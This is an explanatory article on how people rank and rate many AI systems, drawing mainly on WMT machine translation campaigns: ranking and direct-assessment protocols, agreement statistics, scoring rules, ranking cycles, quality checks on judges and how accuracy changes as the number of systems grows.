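# Human evaluation of many AI systems: ranking and rating protocols, and how accuracy changes with scale

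## The task of ranking AI systems by human judgement, and how its accuracy is measured

In human evaluation of AI systems, people read the systems' output and decide which system does best. Developers use it to choose which version of a model to release, researchers use it to track progress from year to year, and both use it to check automatic scoring programs, which are cheaper but can give misleading results. Comparing two systems this way is fairly simple, but with a dozen or more, the organisers have to decide how many answers a person sees at once, how much each person reads, and what to do when people disagree.

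Suppose a developer has twelve versions of a chat assistant and wants a group of people to find the best one by judging their answers to the same hundred prompts. Each version is a *system*, a term that also covers unrelated models. Each prompt is an *item*; in other evaluations, an item might be a text to translate. One system's response to one item is an *output*, so the developer has 12 × 100 = 1,200 outputs. A person who ranks or scores outputs is a *judge*, and the set of outputs a judge receives as a single task is a *batch*. If ten judges divide the prompts equally, each gets all twelve outputs for ten prompts, a batch of 120. The judges might order several outputs from best to worst (relative ranking), score each output alone (direct assessment), or score several against a reference output with a fixed score (rank-based magnitude estimation).

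In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) collected judgements on twelve English-to-German translation systems and one human translation, with 207 short passages for each, or 2,691 outputs in all.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from translation. WMT began in 2006 as the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. Every year, teams submit translation systems and people judge the results. As Kocmi and colleagues recount, judges first scored outputs for adequacy (whether the meaning is preserved) and fluency, then from 2008 ranked competing outputs, and from 2017 scored single outputs on a continuous scale. By 2025 the campaign covered 60 systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that automatic scores put one system first in all but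 one language pair, but human judges then placed it considerably below the leaders. For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive" human evaluation and said that people, not automatic scores, would judge nearly every submitted system. Researchers in text generation adapted the same protocols. Evaluation of chat assistants followed, with public sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. Applying a result from translation to other tasks, such as judging how safely an assistant handles a dangerous request, is an inference.

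### Three meanings of scale

The size of an evaluation has three dimensions: the number of systems, N (twelve in the developer's case); the number of outputs a judge sees together on one screen, k; and the number of items per judge, which determines how long each judge has to concentrate.

An evaluation of N systems has to put N(N − 1)/2 pairs in order, which is 66 pairs for 12 systems and 276 for 24. The number of outputs on each screen, k, can stay the same as N grows. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) re-examined the 2010 WMT campaign, which had 13 to 26 systems depending on the language pair, counting the human translation that the organisers entered as a system. A judge always ranked five outputs at a time, which yields ten pairwise comparisons. If the organisers draw the five at random, any given pair of systems appears together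 on 10/66 of the screens when N is 12, about 15%, and on fewer than 4% when N is 24. A larger N with the same k therefore makes each judgement no harder, but it leaves less evidence about each pair. The number of items per judge can grow independently of both N and k, so a developer who shows one output at a time can still exhaust a judge by assigning all 1,200.

### Working without an answer key

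Accuracy would ordinarily mean closeness to the true order of the systems, but usually nobody knows that order. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that people often run evaluations to establish the ground truth they would need to check accuracy.

To a limited extent, organisers can check judges' accuracy directly by planting outputs with known flaws. In the error-span study, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, and judges scored the intact version higher in 86% of cases under one protocol and 78% under another. This tests whether judges are paying attention to gross damage, but not whether they can distinguish two good systems that differ slightly, which is the case that matters for a release decision. For that case, researchers use indirect measures.

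### Agreement between judges

For rankings and other categories the usual measure is kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

The formula compares how often two judges agree, P(A), with how often they would agree by luck alone, P(E). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When two judges compare systems S1 and S2, each can prefer S1, prefer S2 or call a tie. The 2010 WMT organisers treated these three verdicts as equally likely, which makes P(E) = 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. The judges agreed in about 65.8% of comparisons, so κ = (0.658 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.487. Bojar and colleagues objected that ties were much rarer than one in three. Ties made up 16.8% of comparisons, which raises P(E) to 0.374 and lowers kappa to 0.454 for the same judgements.

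A kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" agreement by Landis and Koch's rule of thumb, which starts that category at 0.4, but by Krippendorff's, anything under 0.67 is unfit even for tentative conclusions. Kappa is also higher when comparisons are easy. Judges readily agree that a human translation is better than a machine's, and when Bojar and colleagues excluded the human translations, kappa fell from 0.487 to 0.439. The number of systems seems to matter less. Among the eight language pairs, the highest kappa (0.594) came from a comparison of 17 systems and the lowest (0.444) from one of 18.

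For scores on a continuous scale there is the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between outputs which the judges see alike:

ICC = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + V(judges) + V(error))

V(judges) is the variance from some judges being harsher than others, and V(error) is everything left over. With made-up variances of 150 for outputs, 20 for judges and 80 for error, the ICC is 150/250 = 0.60. If four judges score every output and the organisers average their scores, V(judges) and V(error) shrink to a quarter and the ICC becomes 150/175, about 0.86. An ICC therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it describes a single judge or an average. Some versions also drop V(judges), because a uniformly harsh judge still orders the outputs correctly. For a single judge, that gives 150/230, or 0.65.

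Mean absolute error is cruder: take the gap between two scores for each output, ignore the sign, and average.

MAE = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

A low mean absolute error between two judges doesn't mean they rank outputs in the same order. Suppose one judge gives four outputs 80, 70, 60 and 45, and a harsher judge gives them 70, 60, 50 and 35. The mean absolute error is 10 points, though both judges rank the outputs in the same order. Two cautious judges who use a narrow range of scores might give 76, 75, 74, 73 and 73, 74, 75, 76. Their error is only 2 points, but their rankings are exact opposites. The first pair is more useful for finding the best system because they agree on the order.

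### Comparing whole rankings

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are:

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

C counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D counts the pairs they reverse. If two rankings of twelve systems differ on 6 of the 66 pairs, τ = (60 − 6)/66, about 0.82. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings −1. (There are variants for data with many ties.)

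The tau between two judges' rankings depends heavily on how much data goes into each ranking. Riley and colleagues had professional translators judge 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. When they ranked the systems separately on each document, the average tau between two judges was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When they used all the documents that the two judges shared, tau rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Agreement became higher for Chinese than for German probably in part because each pair of Chinese judges shared about 90 documents to average over, while the German pairs shared far fewer.

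Researchers can test a cheaper protocol against one they trust by measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that both protocols put in the same order. In Kocmi and colleagues' error-span study, the trusted protocol was MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained professionals mark each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In the cheaper protocol, ESA, judges mark errors without naming the type and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Thirteen systems, counting the human translation, make 78 pairs, so each wrong pair lowers accuracy by 1.28 percentage points. ESA ordered 74 of the 78 pairs correctly, or 94.9%. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated MQM with new judges, it also reached 94.9%, so the four wrong pairs should not be blamed on ESA. Some systems may be too close in quality to order reliably, and the trusted ranking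 is itself based on human judgements.

Stability is the extent to which an evaluation ranks systems in the same order when somebody repeats it or runs it on part of the data, so measuring it doesn't require a trusted protocol for comparison. Riley and colleagues simulated repeats by drawing subsets from their ratings, and proposed a strict measure called stable ranking probability. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) took a simpler approach, drawing 1,000 random subsets of a given size and counting how often pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the full data.

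Some pairs of systems are practically equal, so their order will never be clear. Organisers therefore group systems that cannot be reliably distinguished into significance clusters. They usually sort the systems by average score, run a statistical test on each pair, and draw a line wherever every system above it significantly beats every system below. Suppose systems A, B and C average 78, 76 and 74, and only the difference between A and C is significant. No line can be drawn, so all three share a cluster even though A reliably beats C.

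The number of clusters depends on the amount of data as well as on the systems. Kocmi and colleagues got fewer clusters from their sample than the full WMT data had given, and attributed this to the smaller sample. Comparing more systems also produces more false differences unless the organisers correct for the number of tests. Without that correction, twelve identical systems would show about three "significant" differences among their 66 pairs by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

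### Noisy judgements, stable rankings, and shared mistakes

Individual scores are often unreliable. For ESA, Zouhar and colleagues found a Spearman correlation (1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones) of only 0.376 between the scores of two groups of judges, and only 0.222 between judges' scores and their own repeat scores for the same outputs. Yet 40 passages, about a fifth of the data, were enough to put roughly 90% of the system pairs in the same order as the full set of 207. With 190 passages the figure was 98.5%, but close agreement is expected when the sample is nearly the whole set.

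The arithmetic behind this is simple. Zouhar and colleagues model a score as

y = a − d + ε

where *a* is the system's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the item, and ε is the judge's error on that occasion. All systems respond to the same items, so *d* drops out when one compares them. The errors shrink with averaging. If a typical error is 20 points, the error in a system's average over 100 items is 20/√100 = 2 points, and in the difference between two systems about 2.8. A true gap of 10 points will nearly always show. A gap of 1 point remains close to a coin toss.

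All of this assumes that the errors do not favour any particular system. One of the developer's twelve assistants might write long, confident answers, with an invented fact in every fifth one. If the judges like the style and check nothing, they will all rank this assistant first. Kappa and tau will both be high, and a new panel next month will pick the same winner. But if the developer wanted the most truthful assistant, the evaluation has failed, and adding more judges of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

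In the error-span study, Kocmi and colleagues had an ESA panel and a new MQM panel mark errors in the same translations. The ESA marks covered 77% of the MQM panel's marks, and the MQM panel's marks covered 85% of ESA's. These figures are raised by counting outputs with no marks as full overlap. But the original WMT experts had marked more than six times as many errors as the new MQM panel, and each new panel covered only about 30% of the experts' marks. Either the new panels overlooked most of the errors or the experts marked many trivial ones, and the agreement between the new panels is not evidence for either explanation.

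Judges can also agree more because they have seen the same hints. Zouhar and colleagues gave judges translations in which an automatic error-finder, GEMBA, had already marked likely mistakes. The correlation between two groups' overall scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between scores calculated from their error marks doubled, from 0.327 to 0.671. The researchers attribute the doubling to the existing marks. They take the better agreement on overall scores as a sign of quality, which it may be, but judges who follow the same misleading hint would also agree more. GEMBA runs on the language model GPT-4, and both GEMBA and the judges it assisted gave first place to a translation system that also ran on GPT-4. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards such systems. GEMBA alone was more consistent than the unaided human panel. From 40 passages, it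 recovered about 93% of its own full ordering, compared with 90% for the panel.

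## Relative ranking: ordering several outputs side by side

In relative ranking, a judge only has to put the outputs in order, without learning a rating scale. WMT ranked its systems this way until 2016 and published the individual judgements, so other researchers could reanalyse the results. Most of the problems they found come from combining thousands of small rankings into one list of systems.

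### The five-way ranking

At WMT in 2010, the judge saw a source sentence, a professional translation of it (the reference) and the outputs of five systems. The judge ranked the outputs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), with ties allowed. Every language pair had more than five systems, so no judge ranked all of them at once. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010) drew the five at random and relied on a large sample to make the comparisons fair (*Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*).

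The organisers entered the reference in the draw as another system, so the same sentence could appear twice, once labelled as the reference and once unlabelled among the five outputs. This helped them catch judges who clicked at random, because an attentive judge nearly always ranks the professional translation first.

Each web page held three rankings, for three consecutive sentences, and a batch was 20 pages, or 300 outputs. Two pages repeated earlier ones exactly, to check whether each judge was consistent. Another nine used sentences from a small pool of 60, so that different judges would often see the same text. More than 120 people worked a total of 337 hours.

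Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, uses a real example from the German-to-English task to show how one ranking of five systems becomes ten pairwise comparisons. One judge ranked JHU first, BBN-COMBO second, RWTH and RWTH-COMBO tied for third, and CMU fourth. JHU therefore beats four systems, BBN-COMBO beats three, and RWTH and RWTH-COMBO each beat CMU and tie with each other, for a total of nine wins and one tie. The conversion ignores the distance between ranks, so JHU gets the same credit for beating CMU by three ranks as for beating BBN-COMBO by one.

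Relative ranking collects comparisons quickly. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that judges took 5 minutes and 12 seconds on average for a page of three rankings, which is 104 seconds per ranking, or about ten seconds per comparison. But the ten comparisons from one ranking of five outputs are worth less than ten separate ones, because misreading one output affects four of them.

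### Three ways to score the same comparisons

Suppose a system has W wins, T ties and L losses across all its comparisons. WMT's official score from 2007 to 2011 counted a tie as a success:

(W + T) / (W + T + L)

A stricter version counts only outright wins but keeps the ties in the denominator:

W / (W + T + L)

Bojar and colleagues recommended leaving ties out altogether:

W / (W + L)

The choice of score can reverse the order of two systems. In the 2010 English-to-Czech task, CU-BOJAR led PC-TRANS 65.6 to 62.1 under the official score but trailed it 45.0 to 49.4 under the stricter one. The table also includes ONLINEB, an anonymous online service. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

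| System | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) | Wins plus ties (%) | Wins / (wins + losses) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINEB | 49.1 | 21.3 | 29.6 | 70.4 | 62.4 |
| CU-BOJAR | 45.0 | 20.6 | 34.4 | 65.6 | 56.7 |
| PC-TRANS | 49.4 | 12.7 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 56.6 |

Each system had about 1,500 comparisons, so Bojar and colleagues doubted that the reversal was due to chance. Their explanation is that CU-BOJAR ran on Moses, a widely used translation toolkit, and resembled other entries so closely that judges often called a tie. The output of PC-TRANS, a commercial product hand-tuned over many years, tended to be either better or worse than the outputs ranked beside it. PC-TRANS was the sole winner of 71 five-way rankings and CU-BOJAR of 53, although PC-TRANS appeared in slightly fewer rankings.

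A system with many near-copies in the field therefore gets a higher official score and a lower stricter score. A developer comparing twelve versions of one assistant should expect many ties, and the versions closest to the common ancestor would gain most from the official score. Leaving ties out makes CU-BOJAR and PC-TRANS practically equal, which seems the fairest reading of these figures. It also restores ONLINEB's clear lead, which the stricter score had erased.

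WMT accepted the argument and in 2012 dropped both ties and comparisons with the reference from its official score (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012, *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*).

### How well judges agree on a ranking

Kappa averaged 0.494 between different judges and 0.654 between a judge's repeated verdicts over the eight language pairs of 2010. Both averages include the easy comparisons with the reference. Leaving these out of the pooled data lowered kappa within judges from 0.633 to 0.601, a smaller drop than between judges.

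Sentence length mattered more. Bojar and colleagues found that, without the reference, agreement between judges was reasonable only for source sentences of up to about ten words. Beyond that, kappa tended to fall below 0.4, the lower limit of "moderate" agreement. Half of the sentences had 20 words or more. With five long translations on the page, a judge has to remember which one dropped a clause and which got a verb wrong, then decide which mistake is worse. Bojar and colleagues advised WMT to show fewer outputs at once, at least for long sentences, or to split long sentences at clause boundaries.

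That advice is sensible, but these data cannot confirm it because k was always five. A smaller exercise in the same paper gives some reason to doubt it. Six people compared two systems, CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO, on the same 63 sentences, and could choose either system, "both fine" or "both wrong". All six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences, and pairwise kappa averaged 0.407. People can therefore disagree a good deal even when comparing only two outputs. However, the sentences and possible answers differed from those in the main campaign, so this result is weak evidence about whether two outputs are easier to judge than five.

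Some of that disagreement was about standards. The first two judges were the systems' main authors, who didn't know which system had produced which output. In 15 cases, one of them accepted a translation as fine or preferable where the other had rejected both candidates. Each also slightly preferred his own system, apparently without recognising it.

Other disagreements arose over identical outputs. Two systems produced the same Czech sentence for "It's not completely ideal", and one judge gave the two copies ranks 2 and 5 in one ranking, then 5 and 4 in another. By 2016 the organisers were merging identical outputs before judges saw them and applying the judgement to every system that had produced the text. This prevented such contradictions and produced more comparisons for the same work. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues got 569,287 comparisons from 32,499 five-way rankings, which would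 normally give 324,990.

The reference can mislead judges too. In one English source sentence from 2010, a company called FCC awarded a tunnel contract in Slovenia, but in the Czech reference FCC received the contract. Both systems followed the source. In the six-person exercise, three people trusted the source and called both translations fine, while the other three trusted the reference and called both wrong.

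In one repeated evaluation, judges who agreed more with each other produced a similar final order. *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees* (Vela and van Genabith, 2015) repeated the 2013 English-to-German ranking with 37 translation students in place of the original researchers. The students were more consistent, with a kappa of 0.772 within judges and 0.510 between them, compared with 0.649 and 0.457 for the researchers. The two panels agreed on first place and the last three places, and most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking. Only 6 of the 91 pairs of systems changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.87. The students complained that outputs of roughly similar quality were very hard to rank.

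### Unequal opponents

A random draw gives some systems harder opponents than others. The reference is the hardest opponent, and in 2010 it won or tied about 96% of its comparisons. Any system that happened to be compared with it more often than others were took extra losses unrelated to its own quality.

Bojar and colleagues checked whether systems that were compared with the reference more often had lower scores. The correlation was −0.433 for English to German and −0.411 for English to Spanish, but +0.341 for Spanish to English and a negligible −0.107 over all language pairs. Comparisons with the reference do lower a system's score arithmetically, but only slightly. In the English-to-German task, the reference appeared in 19% to 26% of a system's rankings. Only one of the system's four comparisons in such a ranking is against the reference, so the reference accounts for roughly 5% to 6.5%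 of all its comparisons. If a system scores 55% against other machines and always loses to the reference, its overall score is 52.4% when the reference appears in 19% of its rankings and 51.4% when it appears in 26%. That one-point difference is enough to reverse the order of closely ranked systems, such as PC-TRANS and the next system in the English-to-Czech results, which were 0.1 points apart.

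Lopez pointed out that leaving out the reference solves only part of the problem, because a system can also be unlucky in how often it is compared with the strongest system. The WMT organisers had seen a similar effect in earlier campaigns, where participants could not rank their own systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues recall in their 2012 report that when the owner of a very good system did a lot of judging, competitors' scores crept up because none of those rankings included the good system.

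Lopez's four-system example shows how an uneven draw can produce a wrong order even when every single judgement is right. Suppose A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, and judges always see this correctly. The number of comparisons differs from pair to pair:

| Comparison | Times compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | A |
| A and C | 1 | A |
| A and D | 2 | A |
| B and C | 1 | B |
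| B and D | 1 | B |
| C and D | 2 | C |

B has five comparisons, three of them against A, which always wins. B wins the other two, for a score of 2/5. C has four comparisons, only one of them against A, and also wins two, for a score of 2/4. The official score therefore ranks C above B, although B beats C whenever they meet. The example has no ties and no reference, so the other two scoring rules also wrongly rank C above B.

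One remedy is to calculate the win rate against each opponent separately and average the results, so that meeting A three times counts no more than meeting it once. B then scores 0 against A, 1 against C and 1 against D, an average of 2/3. C averages 1/3, so the order is correct again. Callison-Burch and colleagues call this method "expected wins". WMT used it in 2013 and switched to TrueSkill, a statistical rating method, in 2014.

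Real data contain the same kind of conflict, usually with less certainty about which system is better. In the 2010 English-to-Czech task, CU-TECTO scored 60.1 and CU-BOJAR scored 65.6. Yet in the 81 rankings that included both systems, judges preferred CU-TECTO in 37 and CU-BOJAR in 29, with 15 ties. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 37 to 29 about 39% of the time, so the head-to-head result is weak evidence against the official order.

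### Cycles

Lopez proposed ranking systems by direct pairwise comparisons instead of total scores. For each pair, an arrow runs from the system that more judges preferred to the other. Its weight is the margin, so a result of 37 to 29 has a weight of 8. The complete set of arrows is called a tournament. If following the arrows never leads back to the same system, exactly one order fits them all, with the system that beats every other at the top.

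Often they do lead back. Callison-Burch and colleagues give an invented case with three systems:

- A beats B by 20 to 0.
- B beats C by 40 to 20.
- C beats A by 60 to 40.

Every system in the list has lost to at least one other. This can happen even though each five-way ranking is consistent, because different judges compare different systems on different sentences. The cause may be chance, or each system may have a weakness that shows up against one particular rival.

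Lopez picks the order that overrides the fewest judgements. This means finding the minimum feedback arc set, which is the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes every cycle. In the three-system case each arrow has a weight of 20, so the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are equally good.

Twelve systems have 479,001,600 possible orders, but a program can find the best one without checking them all. It builds the ranking from the top down, and each time it adds a system, it counts a penalty for every arrow that points to that system from one not yet placed. For any given group at the top, the program needs to keep only the order with the lowest total penalty, and twelve systems form only 4,096 groups. The general problem is still NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but the 25 WMT cases were easy enough for Lopez to solve them all in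 a few minutes.

Those 25 were the ranking tasks of 2010 and 2011, and only nine of them had no cycles. The 2011 English-to-Czech task was one of the nine, so its systems had a perfectly consistent order, with CU-MARECEK first because it beat each of the other nine systems head to head. But CU-MARECEK came third under both the official score and the rule that ignores ties.

French to English in 2010 was at the other extreme, with 24 systems in Lopez's table and 25 in his text, which probably counts the reference. Even the best possible order violated 61 preferences, and the orders produced by the three scoring rules violated 107, 108 and 118. Lopez concluded that no sensible total order of these systems existed.

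The violations Lopez lists look like near-ties that a few more judgements could have turned either way. The total of 61 is a sum of margins over 24 of the 276 pairs of systems. No margin was larger than six judgements, and eleven were a single judgement. Grouping the systems into significance clusters would have left most of these pairs unordered, and Lopez recommended that WMT reconsider whether it needed a total order.

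Over all 25 tasks, the minimum feedback arc set violated 396 preferences. The official score violated 1,140, the stricter wins-only score 1,215 and the score without ties 979 (the last two with the reference left out). The minimum feedback arc set was bound to have the fewest violations, because it minimises that number. This doesn't show that its order is closer to the truth, and Lopez acknowledged that there was no ground truth to check against.

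The method also ignores useful evidence. In another invented case from the 2012 report, A beats B by 100 to 0 and C by only 60 to 40, while B and C tie at 50 to 50. C is probably better than B, since it lost to A by less, but the minimum feedback arc set gives no basis for choosing between them. In the real English to German results that year, Lopez's method put RBMT-4 first because it had beaten ONLINE-B by 45% to 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and had tied with RBMT-3. Across all opponents, RBMT-4 had won 57.7% of its decided comparisons, compared with 64.1% for ONLINE-B and 62.7% for RBMT-3. The organisers kept the win rate without ties as the official score, which seems right on this evidence, provided that opponents are assigned reasonably evenly.

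### Larger fields

Cycles were much more common in large tasks. Ten of Lopez's 25 tasks had eight systems or fewer, and eight of those had no cycles. All eight compared between two and eight system combinations, which are programs that merge the output of several translation systems. Of the fifteen tasks with ten or more systems, only English to Czech in 2011 had no cycles.

That exception had ten systems and 17,875 comparisons, more than any other task. With the reference counted as an eleventh system, each pair had about 325 comparisons. French to English in 2010 had 8,294 comparisons spread over far more pairs, or about 28 per pair. Ignoring ties, if the better of two systems wins 55% of the time, the weaker one will still come out ahead in nearly a quarter of samples of 28, but in fewer than 4% of samples of 325. Larger fields also have more groups of three systems that could form a cycle.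 Four systems make 4 such groups, and 24 systems make 2,024.

These data cannot separate the effect of having more systems from the effect of having few comparisons per pair, because each task had whichever systems teams chose to enter, and the tasks also differed in language, judges and amount of judging. Among the three tasks with exactly eight systems, the one without cycles had about 107 comparisons per pair, while the two with cycles had about 137 and 174, which does not fit a simple rule that more comparisons mean fewer cycles.

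The 2012 campaign also leaves it unclear whether pairs are easier to separate when there are fewer systems or when each system gets more judgements. In the Czech-to-English task, which had six systems, Callison-Burch and colleagues could separate almost every pair even at the 1% significance level. With 11 to 16 systems, they could usually separate only about 40% of pairs. But the six-system task also had the most judgements per system, and they separated over 60% of pairs in the English-to-Czech task, which had 13 systems and more judgements than the other large tasks.

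How close the systems are in quality may matter as much as how many there are. Between 2015 and 2016, kappa between judges fell from 0.458 to 0.244 for Czech to English. The 2016 field included several versions of one system that differed only in how their makers had tuned them. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues say that the similar quality of these versions made judging harder, though the number of judges had also grown. If this carries over from translation, a developer ranking checkpoints of a single model would probably need more comparisons per pair than one ranking unrelated systems.

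### How good is the best system?

A ranking does not show whether any of the translations are good. Vela and van Genabith point out that even if all five are bad, one still comes first. In the six-person exercise on CU-BOJAR and CU-TECTO, judges could reject both outputs. They did so in 110 of 378 judgements (29%) and called both fine in only 25. A five-way ranking would have recorded all of these cases as ties or narrow wins, without showing that judges had rejected both outputs in most of them.

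A system's win rate depends on which other systems it is compared with. Suppose an assistant wins 60% of its comparisons against eleven rivals, and the developer then adds twelve much worse versions that it always beats. Its win rate rises to about 81%, though its answers haven't changed. For the same reason, we can't measure progress by comparing a win rate from one year's contest with one from the next.

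The top-ranked system is also not necessarily the most useful one. In a separate test described by Bojar and colleagues, people read short translated texts and answered yes-or-no questions about them. CU-TECTO won, though it had come fourth in the 2010 ranking. Because the test used different texts, the researchers had a small group rank those translations in the usual way. CU-TECTO again landed near the bottom, so people apparently understood its translations better even though they liked them less.

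In 2016 WMT's organisers tried out direct assessment because they wanted to measure absolute quality and to stop a system's score from depending on the outputs shown beside it. Direct assessment replaced ranking the following year.

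## Direct assessment: scoring one output at a time

Yvette Graham and colleagues developed direct assessment from 2013 onwards. Judges see one output at a time and score it from 0 to 100, and they cannot go back and change a score.

### The slider and the batch of 100

In the translation version, the reference appears in grey at the top of the screen and the system's output in black below it. The judge drags a slider to show how far they agree that "the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) describes a slider with numbers only at its ends and plain marks at 25, 50 and 75. Judges score fluency separately, without seeing the reference. WMT's 2016 trial ranked systems by adequacy and used fluency only to break ties, because a system can write fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

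Judges don't see the source text, so they need to know only the target language. This let the organisers recruit them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. But it also means they can't tell when the reference is wrong. With the faulty Czech reference for the Slovenian tunnel contract, for example, they would have had to mark down both correct translations. Microsoft's version avoids this problem by showing bilingual judges the source and no reference (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021, *To Ship or Not to Ship*).

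A batch has 100 outputs. In the original design, 70 are ordinary outputs from the competing systems, and the other 30 check the judge:

- Ten are exact repeats of outputs elsewhere in the batch. A consistent judge should give them similar scores.
- Ten are references presented as if a system had produced them. In the adequacy task the black text is then identical to the grey text, which sounds too easy to be useful, but it caught many people who gave the identical text a low score.
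- Ten are damaged copies of ordinary outputs. Researchers call them "bad references", although the damaged text is a system's output.

The first method of damaging outputs was to delete words, four from a sentence of 9 to 15 words and about a fifth of the words from sentences of more than 20. For the 2016 trial, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues instead replaced part of the output with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference document. In the original design, at least 40 other screens separate the two outputs in each pair, so the judge is unlikely to remember the first score.

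The organisers then run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each judge's scores to check whether the judge scored the damaged copies lower than the originals more consistently than chance would explain. If the p-value is above 0.05, they drop all of that judge's work. Nobody needs to know the right score for an output, and a harsh judge can pass as easily as a lenient one.

In the 2016 trial, 1,307 people scored adequacy and 735 (56%) passed. Of those who passed, 98% showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for repeated outputs, so screening people on repeats would have removed few of them. The organisers collected 341,520 adequacy scores and kept 168,000 (49%). For Turkish to English, they kept only 38%.

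This is wasteful, though the work was very cheap. In early experiments, researchers paid 90 cents for a batch of adequacy scores, which comes to less than two dollars an hour at half an hour per batch. When they raised the rate to a dollar or more, they attracted more people who failed the checks. The design is still in use. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) describes batches of 100 in which repeats and damaged translations make up about a fifth.

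### Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

Some judges rarely go above 60 and others rarely go below. To make their scores comparable, the organisers convert each one to a z-score:

z = (score − judge's mean) / judge's standard deviation

Suppose one judge's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 75 with a standard deviation of 20. A 60 from the first judge and a 95 from the second both become a z-score of 1, because each is one standard deviation above that judge's average. A system's final score is the average of its z-scores.

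Subtracting each judge's mean score removes harshness or leniency. Dividing by the standard deviation of that judge's scores stops a judge who uses the whole slider from having more influence than one who stays between 60 and 80. Neither step can correct the scores of a judge who rates worse outputs above better ones.

Converting raw scores to z-scores usually changes the results little, because each batch contains about the same number of outputs from every system, so a harsh judge lowers all the systems' scores. It can still reverse a close result. In the 2016 English-to-Russian task, AMU-UEDIN had a higher raw average than ONLINE-B (63.4 against 62.5) but a lower average z-score (0.084 against 0.092). The formula treats differences between judges' averages as differences in their scoring habits, but when batches are small or uneven, some judges may have received better outputs.

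A z-score also depends on which other systems are evaluated, so it loses one of the main attractions of direct assessment. In 2016, the best Turkish-to-English system had a raw average of 57.1 and a z-score of 0.163, while the worst of the six Czech-to-English systems had a raw average of 55.8 and a z-score of −0.503. The judges and texts differed, so the raw averages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the best Turkish-to-English system was poor. Its z-score shows only that it did better than the other systems for that language pair. As with win rates, adding several weak versions of an assistant raises the other systems' z-scores, because it lowers each judge's mean. Raw averages are therefore worth reporting alongside z-scores, as WMT did.

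### The cost of a larger field

Evaluating N systems with M scores each takes N × M scores. Graham (2016) estimated in *Direct Assessment* that 500 scores per system might be enough, and that collecting them would take about two and a half hours per system, compared with about eight for WMT's ranking task. At 500 scores each, 12 systems need 6,000 scores and 24 need 12,000. Collecting 100 direct comparisons for every pair of systems would instead take 6,600 comparisons for 12 systems and 27,600 for 24.

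*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) gives this growth in the number of pairs as the reason WMT changed protocol, but that overstates the difference between the protocols. WMT asked each team for a fixed amount of ranking per system, so its judging effort also grew in proportion to N. As the number of systems grew, each pair received fewer comparisons.

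Direct assessment has a similar problem when a developer wants the complete order. Suppose twelve systems are evenly spread over a range of 22 points, so that neighbours are 2 points apart. With 24 systems in the same range, the gap is slightly less than 1 point. When the gap halves, each system needs about four times as many scores for the same confidence in the order, so twice as many systems need about eight times as many scores in total. The total grows in proportion to the number of systems only if the developer accepts the same precision for each system's average.

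Direct assessment seems to yield more information per judgement than ranking. Its developers used crowd workers to repeat WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish to English (12 systems) and English to Spanish (11 systems). With the same number of judgements as WMT, they found about three and a half to four times as many significant differences between systems at the 5% level. This comparison somewhat favours direct assessment, because it counts a five-way ranking as ten judgements although the judge reads only five outputs, so the direct assessment judges read twice as much text. Still, doubling the text would not normally produce such a large gain, and direct assessment took about half as much time per translation as ranking.

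### The trial of 2016

In 2016, WMT ran both protocols on the same systems, for six language pairs into English and one out of English. Researchers ranked outputs, and crowd workers scored them. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues compared the systems' average adequacy z-scores with their official ranking scores using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The last column below is a count from the published scores.

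| Task | Systems | Correlation | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 6 | 0.997 | 1 of 15 |
| Finnish to English | 9 | 0.996 | 3 of 36 |
| Turkish to English | 9 | 0.988 | 1 of 36 |
| English to Russian | 12 | 0.975 | 8 of 66 |
| German to English | 10 | 0.964 | 2 of 45 |
| Russian to English | 10 | 0.961 | 6 of 45 |
| Romanian to English | 7 | 0.920 | 1 of 21 |

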